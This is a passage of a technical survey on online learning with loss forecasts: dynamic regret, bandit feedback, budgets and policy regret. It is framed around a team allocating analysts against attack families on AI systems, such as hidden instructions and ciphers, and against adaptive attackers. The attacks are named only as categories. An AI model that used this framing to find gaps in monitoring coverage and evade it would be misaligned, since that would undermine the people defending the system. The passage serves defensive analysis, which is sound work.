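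The bound with V_T comes from dividing the T rounds into B blocks and letting the standard change only between blocks. This standard's total loss exceeds that of the best allocation in each round by at most 2TV_T/B, because losses can't drift far within a short block. The regret against this standard is about √(D_T B). Choosing B to minimize the sum of these two terms gives a bound proportional to the cube root of T·D_T·V_T.

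The algorithm does not require any of the three quantities in advance. It runs optimistic mirror descent and keeps a running total of each. When the movement so far is too large for the current learning rate, it doubles the parameter that sets the rate, resets the totals and starts again. The learning rate can therefore rise as well as fall. The algorithm relies on full feedback, which lets the defender work out each round's best allocation after the round ends.

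### The rotating campaign

In the rotation, a forecast that copies the loss vector from four weeks ago is wrong only in the first cycle, so D_T stays constant however long the campaign lasts. C_T and V_T both grow in proportion to T. The version of the bound with C_T is then of order √T and the version with V_T is of order T^(2/3), so dynamic regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithms. If the forecast copies last week's loss vector instead, the attacks, C_T and V_T stay the same, but D_T is about T and both versions of the bound are of order T.

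With squared Euclidean distance as the divergence, a defender who knows C_T can get a bound of

4√((1 + D_T)(√2 C_T + 4)).

Measured in Euclidean distance, D_T is 4 and C_T is 1,413, and the bound is 400 weeks' worth of harm out of 1,000. The algorithm actually misses less than four weeks' worth, all in the first cycle. Optimistic Hedge, given the same forecast, misses about 48% of the harm at best, and more at lower learning rates. The difference arises because, once mirror descent with this divergence has put everybody on one family, further evidence for that family can't raise its share and isn't stored. Hedge's weights accumulate all of that evidence, so one week's forecast can't outweigh it.

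The drawback of the high learning rate is that if the forecasts started being wrong every week after the first cycle, this defender would keep following them completely for about 60 weeks.

A simpler way to handle a rotation is to compare the team with a set of strategies, as Jadbabaie and colleagues do, where a strategy is any rule that turns past losses into an allocation. "Put everybody on the family that was worst four weeks ago" is one fixed strategy, even though its allocations change. A team could run plain Hedge over eight strategies, four that copy the worst family from one, two, three or four weeks ago and four that each stay with one family. Hedge's guarantee for eight options over 1,000 rounds is 32.2. In the rotation the team would miss at most about 35 weeks' worth, and if the rotation stopped it would still be within 32.2 of the best fixed allocation. This method protects only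 against patterns that the team's list of strategies covers.

### New attack families, slow drift and forgetting

When a new attack family appears suddenly, a forecast that copies last week is badly wrong once and then right. Only outside intelligence could prevent that error, because nothing in the record predicts the new family. Gradual change of the same total size is much easier to forecast. D_T squares each error, so one jump of 1 adds 1 to it, while a thousand steps of 0.001 add only 0.001 in total. A defender who sees the losses exactly hardly needs an algorithm for slow drift, because putting everybody on last week's best family gives regret of at most order V_T.

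Slow drift is hard to track when the weekly numbers are noisy, because the team has to average over many weeks to see the trend, and the oldest of those weeks are out of date. Besbes and colleagues handled this by restarting gradient descent, a basic form of mirror descent, at intervals. Ignoring constants, each block of n rounds adds √n to the regret, so T/n blocks add T/√n, and drift inside the blocks adds about nV_T. These two terms are equal when n is (T/V_T)^(2/3), which makes the total regret of order T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3). Over 1,000 weeks, the team would restart about every 100 weeks if V_T is 1 and about every 25 weeks if V_T is 8. The team must know a limit on V_T in advance.

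Gradient descent forgets to some extent even without restarts. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) gives the standard bound on its dynamic regret without a forecast,

(d/η)(d/2 + C_T) + (η/2) Σ_t ‖x_t‖²,

where d is the largest distance between two allocations. For the switch from hidden instructions to ciphers, the best learning rate is 0.045 and the bound is 134. After the switch this defender takes about 45 weeks to move everybody to ciphers and misses about 23 weeks' worth of harm on the way, against Hedge's 494.

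Hedge is one version of follow-the-regularised-leader, and the two share the same weakness. In its usual form, follow-the-regularised-leader can have dynamic regret proportional to T after a single switch, and many researchers concluded that it doesn't suit changing environments. *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2025) traces the problem to the algorithm's growing record of past rounds. With a Euclidean regulariser and a learning rate of 0.045, a lead of 22 weeks is already enough to assign everybody to hidden instructions. Another 478 weeks of the same evidence don't change the allocation, but they add to the record, so when the attacks change, new evidence has to offset all 500 weeks.

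Their remedy is *pruning*. Whenever the record is so lopsided that the algorithm would give some family a negative share if negative shares were allowed, pruning replaces the record with a smaller one that leads to the same allocation. Other researchers have used discounting, which shrinks every past loss by a constant factor each round. Pruning's advantage is that it discards only evidence that no longer affects the decision, so it doesn't shorten the memory of a defender whose effort is still spread over several families.

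### Drift with noise

Most real attack records probably combine a shifting pattern with a good deal of randomness. Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, study a setting between losses that follow one fixed distribution and losses that an adversary chooses freely. In this *stochastically extended adversarial model*, each round's loss is drawn from a new probability distribution, which an adversary may have chosen. The difficulty is described by the noise σ², which is the sum of the variances of each round's draw, and the drift Σ², which is the sum of the squared changes in the average loss from one round to the next.

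Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, proved the first dynamic regret bound for this model, using the last round as the forecast. It is of order

C_T + √(1 + C_T) (√σ² + √Σ²),

where C_T is now the movement of the sequence that serves as the standard. That sequence may depend on the distributions but not on the luck of the draw. This removes an unfairness in the strictest form of dynamic regret. When attackers choose a family at random each week, the distribution never changes, and neither does the best allocation that anyone could have planned. The 750 weeks' worth of missed harm no longer counts as regret, because no plan could have avoided it.

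In this model, random variation also limits how much a forecast can help. Suppose the average harm shifts from one family to another by 0.001 a week for 1,000 weeks, and each of four families' weekly losses varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ² is 40 and Σ² is only 0.002. Using last week's losses as the forecast gives an expected error of 80, because the error includes the random variation from both weeks. Averaging the last 20 weeks reduces it to about 42, and someone who knew the attackers' exact plans would still have an error of 40. Intelligence about the attackers therefore adds little to a sensible average here, and could add much more only if the attacks changed suddenly.

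Some of the noise may come from the defender's own sampling. Chen and colleagues show that if a team estimates a round's losses from B randomly chosen cases, the variance is at most 4G²/B, where G is the largest possible slope of the loss. Reading four times as many cases therefore halves the noise's contribution to the bound.

They also apply the model to *online label shift*, where the proportions of classes change but the examples within each class look the same as before. A monitoring team faces something similar when the mix of attack families changes but the attacks in each family don't. The method estimates the current mix by running an old classifier on unlabelled data and correcting for its known errors. Suppose attacks are either ciphers or fiction, and the classifier labels 80% of ciphers and 10% of fiction as ciphers. If it labels 38% of this week's attacks as ciphers, the true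 share of ciphers is 40%. The correction fails when a new family appears, because nobody knows how the old classifier will label it.

### Guarantees since 2015

Jadbabaie and colleagues' bound keeps a term of order √C_T even if every forecast is perfect. Other bounds add a C_T term that good forecasts can't shrink. Mhaisen and Iosifidis object to such terms, and their algorithm has zero dynamic regret under perfect forecasts, however much the best allocation moves. It also takes a forecast of the whole loss curve, so a team with convex losses doesn't have to predict its own allocation to predict the slopes.

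They prove one bound for a defender who doesn't know C_T and a better one for a defender who does. In the rotation, with four uninformed weeks at the start, the first bound is about 1,430 over 1,000 weeks, which is more than the total harm. The second is about 360. A team could always set C_T to its largest possible value and use the second bound, but that amounts to trusting the forecasts, because the bound would be of order T whenever they were poor.

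*A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) builds on an algorithm from *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) that runs many optimistic learners with different learning rates and learns which to follow. The algorithm doesn't need to know C_T in advance. Yu and Zhao add a small correction to the slopes, proportional to how far the allocation has just moved. For smooth convex losses, this correction converts a bound based on forecast error into one based on how much the loss curves change between rounds.

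| Bound | Needs C_T in advance? | Order | In the rotation | In the rotation, forecasts perfect from week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | No | √((D_T + 1) C_T) | √T | √T |
| Mhaisen and Iosifidis, first | No | (1 + C_T) √D_T | T | 0 |
| Mhaisen and Iosifidis, second | Yes | (1 + √C_T) √D_T | √T | 0 |
| Yu and Zhao | No | √((1 + C_T)(1 + C_T + D_T)) | T | T |

The oldest bound, from Jadbabaie and colleagues, does better in the rotation than the newest, from Yu and Zhao, because it compares the defender only with the sequence of each round's best allocation, whose movement the defender can observe along the way. Yu and Zhao's bound covers every possible sequence at once. Without a forecast, no method can guarantee regret better than order √((1 + C_T)T) for every sequence, and in the rotation that is already of order T.

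Low ordinary regret on every stretch of weeks, long or short, does not guarantee the best achievable dynamic regret, although restarting suggests that it should. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, construct cases in which an algorithm does as well as possible on every stretch and still falls short. They restore the connection by letting the algorithm work in a larger space than the real allocations occupy, with a suitably altered loss.

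Two other results from 2026 reduce what a team must know. The algorithms in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) work without a known limit on the size of the losses, although their dynamic bound still contains C_T as a separate term. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (2026) gives a bound of order √(D_T(1 + C_T)), up to logarithms, for a fixed number of families, without advance knowledge of D_T or C_T. This bound would be of order √T in the rotation. The method also requires the defender to see the losses of only two allocations per round.

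## How much is a forecast worth when only inspected attacks are seen?

A monitoring team that spends its week on hidden instructions learns nothing about ciphers, so it cannot update their weight or check its forecast of them. Under bandit feedback, the defender therefore picks the family to inspect at random, according to the shares p_t, and estimates the rest of the loss vector. The forecast then also serves as a baseline for interpreting the result of each inspection.

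### Estimating losses that nobody saw

The standard estimate is *importance weighting*. The team divides the observed loss for the family it inspected by the probability of inspecting that family, and enters zero for every other family. Suppose long conversations have a loss of 0.9 and the team inspects them with probability 10% each week. The estimate is 9 in weeks when the team inspects them and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.9, the true loss. But its standard deviation is 2.7, three times the true loss.

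Rakhlin and Sridharan's remedy is to apply the weighting only to the part that the forecast got wrong:

x̂_t(i) = M_t(i) + (x_t(i) − M_t(i))/p_t(i) if the team inspected family i, and M_t(i) otherwise.

With a forecast of 0.8 for long conversations, the estimate is 1.8 in one week out of ten and 0.8 in the others. It still averages 0.9, but its standard deviation is now 0.3. A bad forecast makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

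This noise makes the regret bound larger with bandit feedback than with full feedback. In the analysis of Hedge, each round adds the sum of the squared estimates, weighted by the shares, to the bound. With full feedback that sum is at most 1. With importance weighting, a family with share p is inspected in a fraction p of rounds and contributes p·(x/p)² in each of them. This averages x² per round, so K families can contribute up to K. Subtracting the forecast M replaces each x² with (x − M)².

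One difficulty remains. If a family has a share of 2%, a forecast of 0.9 and an actual loss of 0.4, an inspection produces an estimate of −24.1, and Hedge would lurch toward that family. Wei and Luo (2018), in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits*, avoid this by running optimistic mirror descent with a different regulariser, the log-barrier, which is the sum of ln(1/p_i) over the families. It rises so steeply near zero that a small share can change only by a small percentage in one round. For an oblivious attacker, their expected regret is at most

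(K ln T)/η + 6η · E[Σ_t (x_t(i*) − M_t(i*))²]

plus a constant, where i* is the best family in hindsight. With the ideal learning rate this is of order √(K ln T · error), and the forecast has to be accurate only about the best family.

The theorem requires η to be at most 1/162, however, so the first term is at least 162 K ln T. For four families and 1,000 rounds that is 4,476, although the defender can't lose more than 1,000. Even with perfect forecasts, the bound falls below T, the most the defender could lose, only after about 5,600 rounds, and below the ordinary bandit guarantee only after about ten million. A system that decides separately on every request might run for that many rounds, but a team that plans by the week never will, so for such a team the result shows only how regret scales.

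The ideal learning rate η also depends on the forecast's error on a family that nobody can identify until the end. Wei and Luo therefore give a second version whose regret depends instead on the forecast's errors on the families the defender inspected. The defender sees those errors, so it can keep a running total and halve η when the total grows too large. This version needs no tuning, and its regret is of order √(K ln T · observed error) + K ln T.

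### Forecasts made from an incomplete record

Most of the simple forecasts in the full-feedback setting copy or average past loss vectors, which the defender no longer has. Wei and Luo offer two substitutes. The defender can approximate the running average by inspecting a random family with a frequency proportional to 1/t, which takes only about ln T rounds in total. It can approximate last week's losses by using the most recent observation of each family, however old.

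An old observation can be badly out of date, but the defender can usually tolerate the error. A family that the defender has long neglected has usually had high losses, so the defender has probably already lost much less than it would have by always choosing that family. The proof needs a learning rate that rises for a family when its share becomes small. The resulting bound is of order K√V, up to logarithms, where V is the sum of the absolute changes in the best family's loss from one round to the next.

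Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Path-length Regret Bounds for Bandits*, found a simpler algorithm whose bound depends less strongly on K. After observing a loss c_t on the family it inspected, the defender does the following:

1. It uses c_t as the forecast for every family in the next round.
2. It updates its running record q with the importance-weighted estimate and the log-barrier.
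3. It leans slightly toward the family it has just inspected, adding 8η(1 − c_t) to that family's share and rescaling the shares to add up to one.

A forecast that is the same for every family doesn't affect the next allocation. Here it only makes the estimates less noisy. It also looks like a poor forecast, because two families can have very different losses even when those losses never change. If the team inspects hidden instructions one week and ciphers the next, the bound includes 4η times the squared difference between the two losses.

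The third step compensates for this. Repeating a recent choice that had a low loss usually works well when losses change slowly, and the gain from it contains the same squared gap with a coefficient of −4η. The two terms cancel, leaving only the change in the loss of the family just inspected. Regret is then of order √(K V∞ ln T) + K ln T, where V∞ is the sum over rounds of the largest absolute change in any family's loss. With η at its maximum of 1/162, the lean moves at most 5% of the effort.

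With full feedback, the corresponding bound depends on squared changes. If the largest change each week is 0.03, then over 1,000 weeks the absolute changes add up to 30 and the squared changes to 0.9. Whether bandit feedback allows the same improvement was an open question until Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Second-Order Path-Length Guarantee for Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that the algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues already has it. With Q as the sum of the squared largest changes, and a learning rate chosen to suit Q, the regret is of order

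K ln(KT) + √(K ln(KT)(1 + Q)).

The earlier proof replaced the effect of the lean with an upper bound that contained absolute changes. Zhang uses an exact equality instead, so the changes appear squared, along with a term that can be positive or negative and mostly cancels from one round to the next. No algorithm can improve on order √(KQ), so the bound can be improved little except in its logarithmic factors. A more complex algorithm that restarts itself gets nearly the same bound without knowing Q, but with an extra factor of √ln T.

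The cancellation depends on the attacker being oblivious. Bubeck and colleagues had already shown that one kind of path-length guarantee is necessarily weaker against adaptive attackers. Small numbers of rounds are also a problem, because with four families and 1,000 weeks, K ln(KT) is 33 before any constants.

None of these forecasts predicts the weekly rotation. Copying the loss vector from four weeks earlier would, but a team that inspects one family a week has seen only one entry of that vector. Outside intelligence, such as a threat report, can describe families the team never inspected, so it is probably worth more, relative to forecasts made from the team's own record, when feedback is poor.

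### When the defender sees one number per round

Some teams divide their analysts among the families and learn at the end of the week only the total harm that got through, not how much came through each family. If the loss is convex, the useful forecast is of how much harm an extra analyst would prevent in each family, which gives the slopes of the loss. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* proves that even an almost perfect forecast of this kind can leave regret of order √T.

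The proof uses a case with two possible worlds. Suppose there are two families and 10,000 rounds, and the harm that gets through varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 units, whatever the defender does. One family is slightly more dangerous. Putting all effort on that family prevents 0.05 more units of harm per round than putting it all on the other, or 500 units in total. A forecast that the two are equally dangerous is nearly correct every round, and its squared errors add up to about 0.001 on the usual scale, where 100 units equal 1.

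The defender has to find out which family is worse. Averaging over 10,000 rounds reduces the chance variation to 0.1 units, which is still twice the difference the defender has to detect. Whatever the defender does, no test on its observations can identify the right family more than 62.5% of the time. Its expected regret is therefore at least (3/16)σ√T, where σ is the standard deviation, or about 190 of the 500 units here. With full feedback, optimistic Hedge with a suitable learning rate would lose at most about 3 units, because it could compare the two families within a single round and the chance variation would cancel.

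More rounds don't help in the worst case, because the proof makes the gap smaller as T grows. The total squared error of the forecast stays constant while the regret grows like √T. So no bound that depends only on the error in the slopes can hold when the defender sees one loss value per round. It is still an open question whether the forecast can improve on the T^(2/3) regret of a standard method for smooth losses.

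Seeing the loss of a second allocation in the same round removes the barrier. The defender chooses a central allocation y and a random direction v, and observes the loss f at y + δv and y − δv, where δ is small. It then estimates the slopes as

M + (K/2δ) · [f(y + δv) − f(y − δv) − 2δ M·v] · v.

Anything that raises or lowers both losses equally cancels in the subtraction. The last term in the brackets removes the difference the forecast predicted, so the noise in the estimate depends on the remaining error. The regret is then of order √(K · error), with no separate √T term.

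This requires smooth losses, whose slopes change gradually as effort shifts. Otherwise the difference in loss between two nearby points may be a poor estimate of the slope at either. Attackers who watch the coverage and switch targets can make the loss jump, which would break the assumption.

### Why separate attack families seem to escape

Wei and Luo's defender also sees one number per round, and its regret does shrink with the forecast error, but that error is measured on loss levels rather than slopes. In the case with two worlds, a forecast of loss levels would miss the chance variation every round. Its total squared error would be about 100, compared with 0.001 for the forecast of slopes, and Wei and Luo's bound would allow regret of order √T. The forecast of slopes has a smaller error because the chance variation affects all allocations equally and so doesn't change the slopes.

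*Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) shows the same barrier with separate families. In its construction, every family's loss in a round equals the same random number, except that one or two families have slightly lower losses. The differences within a round are only of order √(K/T), and the same family is best in every round, yet regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable. Under full feedback, either of these regularities would allow far smaller regret.

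A team faces this problem whenever all kinds of attack rise and fall together. Suppose hidden instructions cause 50 units of harm one week, up from the usual 40. The team can't tell whether attackers are turning to hidden instructions or the whole week was busy. Under bandit feedback, the team therefore has to predict how busy the week will be, which it didn't need to do under full feedback.

### What a second inspection buys

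Instead of predicting the general level, the defender can inspect a second family in the same week. In Thune and Seldin's algorithm (*Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice*, 2018), the defender chooses one family according to its shares and incurs that family's loss. It then picks another at random from the remaining K − 1 and observes its loss without incurring it. The defender updates its weights using only the difference between the two losses, which cancels the effect of a busy week that raises both.

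Regret is then of order ε√(KT ln K), plus smaller terms, where ε is the largest gap between two families' losses in any round. The defender doesn't need to know ε or T in advance. For four families and 1,000 rounds, the full bound is 46 if the gap never exceeds 0.1, compared with 105 for an ordinary bandit algorithm. The two bounds are about equal when the largest gap is 0.3, and the new bound is three times as large when it is 1. The algorithm doesn't use forecasts, but a natural extension would be to subtract a forecast from each of the two observations before comparing them.

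The theory and the result for convex losses both assume that the second observation takes no extra resources, but a monitoring team usually has to divert an analyst to get it. Under the proportional rule, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of harm a week in the four families, putting all four analysts on hidden instructions leaves 60 units. Moving one of them to a random other family each week raises this to 65 on average. Over 1,000 weeks, the extra harm equals 50 weeks' worth at 100 units a week. The gap between families in this example is 0.3, and at that gap the guarantee is no better than an ordinary one, so the second observation doesn't justify moving an analyst.

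The team could save time by inspecting the comparison family for only an hour a week, but its estimate would then depend partly on which attacks happened to turn up in that hour. It could also split its traffic at random into two halves and apply a slightly different allocation to each, as the method for convex losses requires. A busy or quiet week would affect both halves, but each would have its own sampling noise, which would not cancel. Inspecting the second family a week later would make the comparison unreliable, because the general level might have changed in between.

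A red team is in a better position because it can run two attack families against copies of the same system on the same day. The second run takes only computing time and some attention. Even if a patch has just weakened every attack a little, the comparison shows which family works better.

### When the right choice depends on context

Defenders often know something about a case before deciding how to inspect it, such as the customer, the language or whether a document is attached. Wei, Luo and Agarwal study this setting in *Taking a hint* (2020). The defender has a set of rules, each of which uses this context to choose an attack family to check for, and regret compares the defender's results with those of the best single rule. One rule might be to check for hidden instructions whenever there is an attachment and for ciphers otherwise.

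Ignoring constants, logarithms and the numbers of families and rules, regret is of order √D_T without context. With context, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the smaller of √D_T · T^(1/4) and √T, even if it is given D_T in advance. The table gives these orders for T = 10,000, where the regret guarantee without a forecast is 100.

| Typical forecast error per round | D_T | Without context | With context |
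|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Most security teams would consider a forecast very good if it were typically off by 10 units out of 100. Such a forecast improves the guarantee tenfold in the setting without context, but doesn't improve it at all in the setting with context, where a forecast helps only if its total squared error is well below √T.

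Learning is hard when the forecast makes a good option look bad, because the defender seldom chooses that option and so seldom sees evidence that the forecast was wrong. Without context, the log-barrier solves this by keeping small shares from changing too abruptly, but this adds regret that grows with the number of options. With context, the options are the rules, and there may be thousands of them. The lower bound assumes on the order of √(KT) rules, which is 200 for four attack families and 10,000 rounds. A team with only five rules could treat each rule as an attack family and use Wei and Luo's algorithm. On the same rough scale, its regret with D_T = 100 would be about 22.

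For larger sets of rules, Wei and colleagues reach the best possible rate by using the forecast to narrow the choice of families. In each round, the defender considers only families whose forecast loss is within some threshold of the lowest. If a rule recommends any other family, the defender treats it as recommending the family with the lowest forecast. The defender occasionally explores at random, but only among the families under consideration, which should all have similar losses. An excluded family can be better than the one with the lowest forecast only if the forecast for one of them was off by at least half the threshold, so accurate forecasts limit the extra loss from excluding families.

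The benefit disappears because the best threshold rises with D_T. On the table's scale, it is 0.1 when D_T is 1, 0.5 when D_T is 25, and 1, which excludes nothing, when D_T is 100.

All this assumes that the defender knows D_T. If it doesn't, trusting the forecast is dangerous. Wei and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than √T under perfect forecasts, its regret must grow faster than √T in some case where D_T is still small compared with √T. Under full feedback, by contrast, a bad forecast raised the bound by only a constant factor. They also give an algorithm that doesn't need to know D_T and has regret of order √D_T · T^(1/3). With 10,000 rounds, that expression is about 22 if D_T is 1, 215 if D_T is 100, and over 2,000 if the forecasts are as wrong as possible.

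Context also makes consulting many forecasters much less attractive. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters when there is no context, but with context the lower bound has an extra term equal to the number itself. A team that consults 100 forecasters over 10,000 rounds can't expect a better guarantee than one that consults none, even if one of the 100 is always right.

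### Labels that arrive late

Sometimes the defender eventually sees every loss, but too late for the next decision. For example, an investigation may take a month to establish which flagged requests were attacks, so the losses from the previous four weeks are still missing when the defender makes each week's decision. Optimistic Hedge can then use forecasts of the losses for those four weeks and the coming one.

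This is equivalent to having a complete record and one forecast whose error is the sum of the five weekly errors. The bound for optimistic Hedge still applies with that sum in place of e_t. If the forecasts are off by 0.1 every week in the same direction, the sum is 0.5, and the bound for four families and 1,000 weeks rises from 5.3 to 26.3. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, the bound rises to only about 12.

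Without a real forecast, the team would enter 0.5 for everything, and its bound would rise from 26.3 to 132. Delay therefore makes a forecast more valuable in absolute terms, provided its errors don't all have the same sign for weeks at a time. The forecast for a week may also improve before that week's label arrives, for instance if another company reports what it saw that week.

### A budget that can run out

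In every model so far, the defender gets the same amount of effort each round. But a team may have a fixed number of inspection hours for the year, or a red team may have a fixed computing budget. Using more of either now leaves less for later, so ordinary regret bounds no longer apply.

Suppose a team has 500 weeks of inspection to use over 1,000 weeks. In the first half, each week of inspection prevents 50 units of harm. In the second half, each will prevent either 100 units or none, and the team can't tell which from anything in the first half. The best plan is to save all the inspection for the second half if it will prevent harm then, and to use it all in the first half otherwise. A team that uses half its inspection in each half ends up 12,500 units short of the best plan in both cases, and any other division does worse in one of them. This shortfall is an eighth of the total harm if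 each of the 1,000 weeks carried 100 units, and the fraction stays the same however long the period is.

No learning algorithm can avoid this, even with full feedback, because the information arrives after the budget is spent. Without further information, theory guarantees only a fraction of the best result. In *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026) consider a defender that sees the value of every option and how much budget it uses before each decision, but knows nothing about later rounds. If the budget can cover the maximum use per round in a fraction ρ of the rounds, their algorithm guarantees a fraction ρ of what an unlimited budget could achieve, minus a term of order √T. If doing nothing for a round restores β units of the budget, the fraction rises to (ρ + β)/(1 + β). When ρ and β are both 0.1, the fraction is about 18% instead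 of 10%.

A forecast of when inspection will be needed can do much better. In *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) give the defender a *spending plan*, which assigns part of the budget to each round. They took the idea from online advertising, where companies such as Meta and Google predict traffic and recommend how much of an advertiser's budget to spend at each time of day.

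Their method uses two learning algorithms. The first chooses among options based on each option's value minus a penalty, which is the amount of budget the option uses multiplied by a weight. The second raises the weight when budget use runs ahead of the plan and lowers it when use falls behind. The defender may depart from the plan in any round as long as it stays within the total budget. Regret against the best fixed strategy that follows the plan is of order √T/ρ_min, up to logarithms, where ρ_min is the smallest amount the plan assigns to any round. This rate holds under both full and bandit feedback.

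This bound is weak when a plan allocates almost nothing to some rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, an even plan of 0.5 per round gives √T/ρ_min = 200, but a plan that drops to 0.01 in a quiet period gives 10,000, which guarantees nothing because it equals the number of rounds. A second version of the method has regret of order T^(3/4), or 1,000 here, however uneven the plan is.

Regret in this sense doesn't measure how good the plan is. If the team in the earlier example plans to spend everything in the first half, and the second half turns out to be the valuable one, it can follow the plan with zero regret and still prevent only half as much harm as it could have. The √T guarantee holds only if the comparison excludes better-timed strategies. A spending plan therefore needs its own evidence, such as a record of when past attacks came or a known date on which a new model will attract attackers.

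Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, relax the comparison to allow any strategy whose total spending up to each moment stays within G of the plan's. If the plan is to spend half an hour every day, a strategy that spends an hour every second day is never more than half an hour from the plan's total. Stradi and colleagues, in their version for imperfect compliance, measure the gap day by day, so the same strategy departs from the plan by half an hour every day.

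Against the best of F such strategies, and with full feedback, regret is of order

G√(ln F) + √(T ln F),

provided that the value of every option is at most a constant multiple of its cost. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the example with two halves, spending everything early puts a strategy 250 weeks ahead of an even plan by the midpoint. G is then a quarter of T, and the bound again grows in proportion to T.

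Braverman and colleagues also consider a defender that sees what each option is worth and how many hours it takes just before deciding, which amounts to a perfect forecast one round ahead. If the defender can divide its effort freely, the √T term disappears and the regret is of order G√(ln F), however many rounds there are. The remaining regret arises because the defender doesn't know whether the hours would be worth more later, and a forecast of the next round alone can't reduce it.

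## What does a regret guarantee mean when attackers react to the defence?

Suppose there are only two attack families, hidden instructions and ciphers, and the attacker sees each week's allocation before choosing between them. The attacker always uses the family with less cover, or hidden instructions if both have the same. Under the proportional rule, the share of harm that gets through equals the share of effort on the family not attacked, which is always at least half. A defender who puts everybody on the forecast family suffers the full harm in all 1,000 weeks, whatever the forecast.

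Optimistic Hedge does much better. Each week one family has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, so the better of the two loses at most 500 over 1,000 weeks. With a learning rate of 0.037, which suits the worst possible forecasts, regret is at most √(2 × 1,000 × ln 2), or about 37. The defender therefore loses between 500 and about 537. The safeguard against bad forecasts holds even though the attacker sees the allocation first. But the forecast doesn't help, because a defender who ignores it and splits effort evenly loses exactly 500.

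### A forecast that is right until somebody uses it

If the team splits its effort evenly for a year, the attacker uses hidden instructions every week. A forecaster who predicts this is right every time, so the forecast error D_T is zero. That seems like a good reason to start using the forecast.

Suppose the team now starts optimistic Hedge with an empty record. In the first week the forecast shifts the allocation slightly toward hidden instructions, so the attacker switches to ciphers. The team adds this loss to its record, which exactly cancels the next forecast and makes the split even again. The attacker then goes back to hidden instructions, and the cycle repeats. The forecast is wrong in exactly the weeks when it moves the allocation. At a learning rate of 0.037, the team loses about 505 over 1,000 weeks. If it had chosen a very high learning rate because of the forecaster's perfect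 year, it would lose close to 750.

The optimistic bound is still true here, but D_T now depends on what the defender does. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to bounds that depend on how much the losses vary. In its example, a program learns to imitate an expert, and its own choices determine which situations it meets next. The losses don't vary if the program never changes its behaviour, but if it changes a lot, the variation can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and nobody can know the total beforehand.

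Cheng and colleagues assume instead that the slopes of the loss change continuously with the learner's decision. The two-family attacker breaks this assumption, because moving one hour of effort away from an even split can redirect every attack. A forecast of how the attacker would respond to each possible allocation might help, but M_t is a single loss vector and can't represent such a forecast.

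### A comparison with something that could not have happened

So far the attacker has responded only to the current allocation. Ordinary regret is harder to interpret when attackers also respond to earlier ones. Let f_t(p_1, …, p_t) be the loss in round t of a defender who has used the allocations p_1 to p_t. Ordinary regret compares the defender's total with

min_p Σ_t f_t(p_1, …, p_{t−1}, p).

Arora and colleagues point out that this describes a strange situation. The attacker reacts to the allocations the defender really used while the defender secretly uses p every round, so no defender could have obtained that result.

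A defender can get low regret by provoking attacks that no allocation could stop. Suppose that whenever a team puts everybody on ciphers, the attackers spend the next week on a channel the team can't monitor, where all the harm gets through. A team that puts everybody on ciphers every week suffers at least 999 weeks' worth of harm, but its regret is at most 1 because every other allocation would have suffered just as much in those weeks.

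The same flaw affects other ways of judging decisions in hindsight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, study firms that allocate limited stock to arriving customers. The usual standard is the best plan for the requests that actually arrived, but that plan may serve customers who would not have come if the firm had followed it. For any fraction of this standard, however small, they construct a case where no policy achieves that fraction.

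### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which gives the attacker a chance to react to the alternative:

Σ_t f_t(p_1, …, p_t) − min_p Σ_t f_t(p, …, p).

Against an oblivious attacker, the two measures are the same. Against an attacker who reacts, the best fixed allocation may be a mixture even when each round's loss is linear. In the two-family example, an even split loses 500, while putting everything on one family loses 1,000. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) notes that when the attacker always responds to the current decision in the way that is worst for the defender, policy regret measures how far the defender falls short of the best result it could have guaranteed. Optimistic Hedge has a policy regret of at most 37, compared with 500 for following the forecast outright.

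No defender can keep policy regret small against every adaptive attacker. The proof uses an attacker whose behaviour depends only on the defender's first choice. Suppose a team picks one of four families at random in week 1, and nothing gets through that week. If it picked hidden instructions, everything gets through from then on, whatever the team does later. If it picked any other family, nothing ever gets through. Over 1,000 weeks, the team suffers about 250 weeks' worth of harm on average, while always choosing ciphers would have led to none. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T. A defender who always opens with the same allocation, as Hedge does, fares worse, because an attacker can punish that opening with certainty.

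Good forecasts of the next loss vector don't help in this case. Everyone could know that the first week will be harmless and that the losses stay the same from week 2 onward. D_T can be zero and ordinary regret is zero, yet policy regret is about 250. To help, the forecast would have had to describe how the first choice affects later losses.

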